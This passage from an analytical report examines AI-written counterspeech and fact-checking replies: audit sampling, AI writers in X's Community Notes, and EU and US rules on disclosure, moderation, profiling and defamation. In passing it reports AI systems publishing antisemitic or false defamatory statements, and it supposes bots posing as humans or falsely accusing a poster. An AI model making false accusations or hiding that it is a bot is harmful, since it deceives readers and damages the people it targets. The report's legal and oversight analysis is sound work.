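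This assumes that the auditor recognises every bad reply. An auditor who noticed only 30% of them, roughly the rate among the doctors who checked drafted messages, could find no bad replies in a sample of 300 even if 3.3% of all replies, or 330 a day, were bad.

The overall error rate can also be low when the rate for one group is high. If a tenth of the replies go to people who write in African American English, a sample of 300 replies contains about 30 to that group. Finding no errors in those 30 only shows that the group's error rate is probably below 10%. For a more precise estimate, an operator has to draw a separate, larger sample from each group the software is likely to misjudge.

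Audits are much better at detecting a sudden breakdown. 300 checks spread over 24 hours come to one about every five minutes. If half of the bot's replies suddenly turned bad, the chance that six checks in a row would all miss the problem is less than 2%, so the auditor would almost certainly know within half an hour. By comparison, Grok's antisemitic episode lasted 16 hours. But someone with the authority to switch the bot off has to be on duty all night, and the audit doesn't protect people who receive bad replies in that half hour.

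### AI drafts and human raters on X

X combines AI writing with human approval on a large scale, though for corrections rather than counterspeech. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers propose short, sourced notes for misleading posts and rate one another's proposals. An algorithm displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI writers have also been able to propose notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) set out the principle that only human raters decide which notes appear, even when AI writes them.

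*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these writers, which the team runs for X. The system starts with posts on which users have requested a note or questioned the claim. Language models research each post and draft a note, and other models reject drafts that seem unhelpful, repeat a recent mistake or cite an image that doesn't match the post. Over four weeks in June 2026, the system drafted notes for about 240,000 entries in its queues and submitted about 40,000 to the raters, who approved about 3,600 for display. Those made up 52% of all displayed notes, although the system's proposals received only 22% of the ratings.

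AI's share has kept growing. In May, eight AI contributors wrote half of the visible notes, according to Indicator. By September, X's own six accounts were writing 55% of them, according to DiResta and two colleagues (2026) in *Briefing*. X created the programme partly so that users rather than the company would decide what was misleading. Users still approve the notes, but X now writes most of the ones they approve.

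Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same set of posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes on average. But when raters had objections, they called the AI note unnecessary more often than the human one (36.6% against 25.7%), frequently because the model had corrected a joke, a piece of satire or an opinion. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis from an American think tank, found the same weakness. One AI note under a joke post accurately explained where a meme character came from. Raters could reject such a note, but fact-checking would not have stopped it because it was accurate.

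This takes a lot of human reading. R Street counted 304 ratings for every AI note displayed, compared with 908 for every human one. It assumes each rating takes a minute and a half, which adds up to 7.6 hours of people's time per displayed AI note. Even the minimum of about ten ratings would take 15 minutes, far longer than one reviewer spends on a draft. The programme is cheap for X because the raters are unpaid volunteers, but there are too few of them. DiResta and her colleagues report that 88% of all notes lack enough ratings for a verdict.

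It is also slow. R Street found that the median AI note that received a verdict waited six hours for it, and that a tenth of all verdicts took nearly two days or longer. Many posts in the Polish data had collected most of their views within six hours.

Replies to individuals differ from these notes in more important ways than speed. A note gives readers information about a claim, whereas a counterspeech reply publicly rebukes a particular person. Raters may find a reply helpful without considering whether it is fair to that person. Much hate speech also contains no claim that a source could settle. A note can correct the number of doctors at the practice, but "They take everything and give nothing back" needs a different kind of answer.

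Requiring agreement between raters with opposing views would also cause problems. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a viral claim that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers covered it quickly, and both people and bots proposed notes, but none won enough agreement to appear. A reply that defends refugees could fail in the same way wherever people are divided about refugees, which is where the targets most need it. Ten or more raters, instead of one moderator, would also have to read each hateful comment. DiResta still approves each draft from her own AI writer before the raters see it.

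A counterspeech operator could borrow two parts of the programme. It could answer only comments that users ask it to answer, which should reduce replies to harmless complaints, though angry users will sometimes report those too. It could also ask a mixed panel, including members of the groups under attack, to rate its pre-approved messages. Collecting three hundred ratings is reasonable for a sentence that the bot will post ten thousand times, though excessive for a single reply.

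## What law and platform rules require

No law in force in the European Union or the United States in December 2026 seems to require a person to approve generated counterspeech before posting, though EU law rewards careful review in some cases. Podolak et al. and Bär et al. ran their trials on X, which now bars most uninvited automated replies, whether or not a person has read them.

### Telling people that a bot is replying

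Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first relevant duty falls on providers, who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it into service under their own name. They must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems covered. The duty applies even if the bot starts the exchange or the exchange ends after one reply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

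In the Commission's view, operators are exempt from disclosure only if replies are "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors", not if a person merely could have stepped in. A volunteer who checks a draft, posts it from her own account and deals with the responses fits that description. A contractor who clicks "approve" for an anonymous bot account probably does not, so the operator would still have to disclose that the account is a bot.

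The duty may also apply to pre-approved messages. The guidelines exclude simple rule-based replies, but using a trained classifier to choose who receives which message could make the whole system an AI system.

People must get the notice by their first interaction, where they won't easily miss it. A line in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a vague word such as "assistant". The Act exempts cases where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission would allow this only when almost no doubt remains, so most systems open to the general public would not qualify. The Polish bot identified itself on its profile, which many readers of a thread never open. A label in the reply or beside the account name would be safer.

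The Act does not cover systems that researchers build and use solely for scientific research. A trial with disguised accounts might therefore comply with it, although research ethics and data protection law still apply.

### When careful review replaces a label

The second duty falls on deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. They must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. "Two of the practice's five doctors left in spring", posted on a newspaper's open page, probably qualifies because anyone can read it, it states a fact, and it concerns public health. The joke about the goalkeeper might not, because the Commission excludes short texts that convey no real knowledge, opinion or fact. A short post can still qualify, since one of the Commission's examples is a storm warning on a weather institute's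 social media profile, but none of the examples is a reply in an argument.

Deployers don't need the label if they meet two conditions. Somebody must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's strict interpretation, reviewers need relevant knowledge and must check the substance of the text, including the facts. Cursory approval or a check by a second AI system does not count. The exception no longer applies if a model rewrites the text after a person has approved it. Whoever holds editorial responsibility should also publish their name or function and their contact details.

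Counterspeech could meet these conditions. A newspaper should qualify if its moderator calls the medical practice before approving the reply and the publisher accepts legal responsibility for it. The experts in Martone and colleagues' study, who spent about eight minutes on each draft, came close to the review the Commission describes. A system that publishes whatever the reviewer has not blocked in time would not meet the conditions, at least for replies that nobody reviewed.

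Under Article 50, operators can therefore review the text instead of labelling it, but they don't have to review it before posting. A properly labelled bot could publish 10,000 unreviewed replies a day without breaching the article. Labels seem to do little to reduce an argument's persuasiveness, so many operators will probably prefer labelling to eight minutes of checking. Operators who do check the text may still have to disclose the bot under the first duty, because the two exceptions have different conditions.

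The start dates of these two duties did not change. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Within Article 50, it gave extra time only for a separate duty to add machine-readable marks to generated content. Only providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August got this extension, which ended on 2 December.

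Breaching Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Anyone who believes an operator has broken the rules can complain to the authorities.

### A reply is not a removal

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform to give a user its reasons when it removes or demotes their post, or suspends their account, because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. The platform must also disclose any use of automation in the decision. Article 20 lets the user complain about the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the complaint process, and the platform may not decide a complaint by automated means alone. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20.

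The DSA thus provides for human review after a moderation decision. It lets software delete a comment without anyone's approval, so it would be surprising if it required approval for a reply that leaves the comment in place.

A reply is probably not the kind of decision that triggers these duties. The DSA defines content moderation broadly, as a platform's activities aimed at detecting or addressing illegal or forbidden content, so a platform's own counterspeech bot might qualify. But the duty to give reasons applies to restrictions, and a reply does not restrict anything. If the system also moves the comment to the bottom of the thread, that is a restriction, and the poster is entitled to receive reasons and to complain. An NGO that runs a bot on somebody else's platform is not moderating in this sense, because the DSA treats it like any other user.

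Much hateful content is lawful, and Obermaier and colleagues point out that the DSA hardly reaches it except by requiring very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. These platforms must also assess a new function before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A bot that argued with millions of users might well need such an assessment. This requirement is the closest the DSA comes to control before posting, but it covers the design of the system, not individual replies.

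### Reading a poster's history

Cima and colleagues' best replies drew on the poster's earlier comments. In the EU, those comments are personal data even though anyone can read them, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats automated analysis of someone's interests or behaviour as profiling. The operator needs a legal basis for this profiling, most likely a legitimate interest that the poster's interests and rights do not outweigh. The poster can object, and the operator must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

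People who argue about refugees often reveal their politics, religion or ethnic origin. The GDPR generally forbids processing such data, but one of its exceptions covers information that a person has manifestly made public. That exception may cover a comment under a newspaper story, but it is a much weaker basis for a political profile that a model inferred from two years of posts about other things. An operator can avoid most of this problem by giving the model only the comment and its thread.

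The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. One public reply would rarely have such an effect, but a hidden score that determined who lost their account could. The poster would then usually have a right to human intervention.

### Bot law and Section 230 in the United States

California passed the best-known American bot law in 2018. As passed, it forbids people to mislead someone in California about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Operators who clearly disclose that they are using a bot are not liable. Most counterspeech sells nothing, so the law would matter mainly around elections, for example if a disguised bot answered hateful comments about a candidate to win her votes.

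The law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person. If a person approves every reply, the operator could argue that the account is not a bot. In Europe, approval would help the operator much less unless that person also took over the conversation.

American platforms owe much of their protection from lawsuits to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It prevents courts from treating a platform or user as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It does not protect anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. When a bot's operator chooses the target and the prompt and a model writes the text, it is hard to call that text somebody else's information. Courts have not yet settled whether Section 230 covers generated text.

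Courts have heard some defamation claims over AI-generated text. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist did not believe the claim. The operator of a counterspeech bot would have a weaker case on both points, because strangers read its replies in public and most of them have never seen a warning from the model's supplier.

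### What X, Reddit and Bluesky allow

X's *Automation rules* (2026) forbid automated replies based on keyword searches alone. The recipient must have asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it, must have an easy way to opt out, and may get only one automated reply per interaction. AI reply bots also need X's written approval in advance. According to PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026), X has enforced part of this through its programming interface since 23 February 2026, accepting a reply only if the original poster mentioned or quoted the replying account. *Fix* (2026), a guide by the software vendor OpenTweet, says that the block does not affect customers with enterprise contracts, but X's written rules make no such exception.

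Podolak and colleagues' system searched for keywords and replied to the people it found, with a person reading every draft. X's current rules would still forbid this because the recipients had not invited the replies. A person who writes or adapts a reply and posts it by hand is not automating anything, so the rules favour co-writing over automatic posting, with or without review.

X's *Developer Guidelines* also require an "Automated" label on the profile, the operator's name in the bio and a link to an account that a person manages. Bots may not pose as humans. Developers may not infer or store users' political beliefs, religion or alleged crimes, or monitor users without their consent. If Hutchins ran his system on X, its watchlist of trolls and its prompt describing the model as a human being would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

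Reddit puts more weight on identification. Since 31 March 2026, an [App] label has appeared on the profiles of automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The *Responsible Builder Policy* requires developers to get explicit approval before using Reddit's programming interface and forbids them from hiding what they are doing. Reddit's Rule 8 now also requires AI agents to identify themselves and register. Bilewicz and colleagues' bot, which used a bought account and a male username, would break these rules today. Reddit might accept a labelled and registered version.

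Bluesky's *Developer Guidelines* count automated interactions that notify a user, including replies, as spam. Bluesky has also offered a voluntary label for automated accounts since March 2026, but it depends on the operator's honesty. The blogger astral100 describes a bot that kept posting about 142 replies a day without the label after another user had asked its operator to add it, though this one example doesn't show how common such cases are.

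### One false accusation, three operators

Suppose a man in the EU comments under the newspaper's story that two doctors have left the practice and nobody has replaced them. A bot replies, "You have been spreading hate against refugees for months." He has never mentioned refugees. The table compares his position when the bot's operator is the platform, an NGO or a private individual.

| Rule | Platform | NGO | Private individual |
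|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Must disclose the bot, and label unreviewed text on public matters | The same, if it built the bot | No labelling duty for purely personal use, but may have to disclose a bot he built |
| DSA | No hosting protection for its own reply | Host must handle a notice about the reply | Host must handle a notice about the reply |
| GDPR | Applies | Applies | Probably applies, because the reply is public |
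| Platform's bot rules | Written mainly for outsiders | Apply | Apply |
| Liability for the accusation | Answers for its own words | Answers for its own words | Answers personally |

The AI Act gives the man little help with the accusation itself, because a bot can disclose that it is a bot, be correctly labelled and still post false statements about him. The EU abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, so his claim would rest mainly on national defamation or personality law.

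National courts can treat a bot's words as its operator's. In 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely stated on X that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. The court held xAI responsible for the statement, although no employee had written it. The decision was provisional and other courts may disagree, but the case is close to that of generated counterspeech, where a bot's public reply may also contain a false factual claim.

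In both Europe and the United States, whether a reply is defamatory depends partly on its exact wording. "This comment is hateful" would often count as an opinion, particularly while the comment is still there for readers to judge. "You have been spreading hate for months" comes closer to a statement of fact, and the poster's old posts can disprove it. A bot that tailors its replies to a poster's history is more likely to make such factual claims, which readers are less able to check. In the United States, a private person suing for defamation would generally also have to prove that the operator was at least negligent.

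If an NGO or a private individual runs the bot, the user it replied to can notify the platform that the reply is illegal. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that hosts a user's post is not liable for it as long as the platform doesn't know the post is illegal and acts quickly once it does. If the platform leaves the reply up, the user can file a complaint through its complaint system, which must involve qualified staff. A platform that runs the bot itself can't claim this protection from liability, because no user supplied the words.

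An NGO that builds its own bot is usually both provider and deployer under the AI Act, so it must meet both duties with far fewer lawyers than a platform has. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) also makes users responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf, so the NGO could not shift the blame to X just because the software had posted without human approval.

The AI Act exempts private individuals who deploy AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The exemption ends if they regularly earn money from the activity, and it does not cover the duties of a provider. The Commission gives no example of a hobbyist who connects a commercial model to his own account, so it is unclear whether such a person counts as a provider. The GDPR also has a household exemption, but the EU's Court of Justice has held since 2003 that it does not cover publishing personal data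 to an unlimited audience online. Private individuals also have to pay any damages themselves.

Review would affect all three in the same way. An operator who had someone check the man's history before posting could show that it took care, and would probably have stopped the reply. But if the reviewer approved the accusation without looking at his history, the man could point out that someone had the chance to check it and did not.
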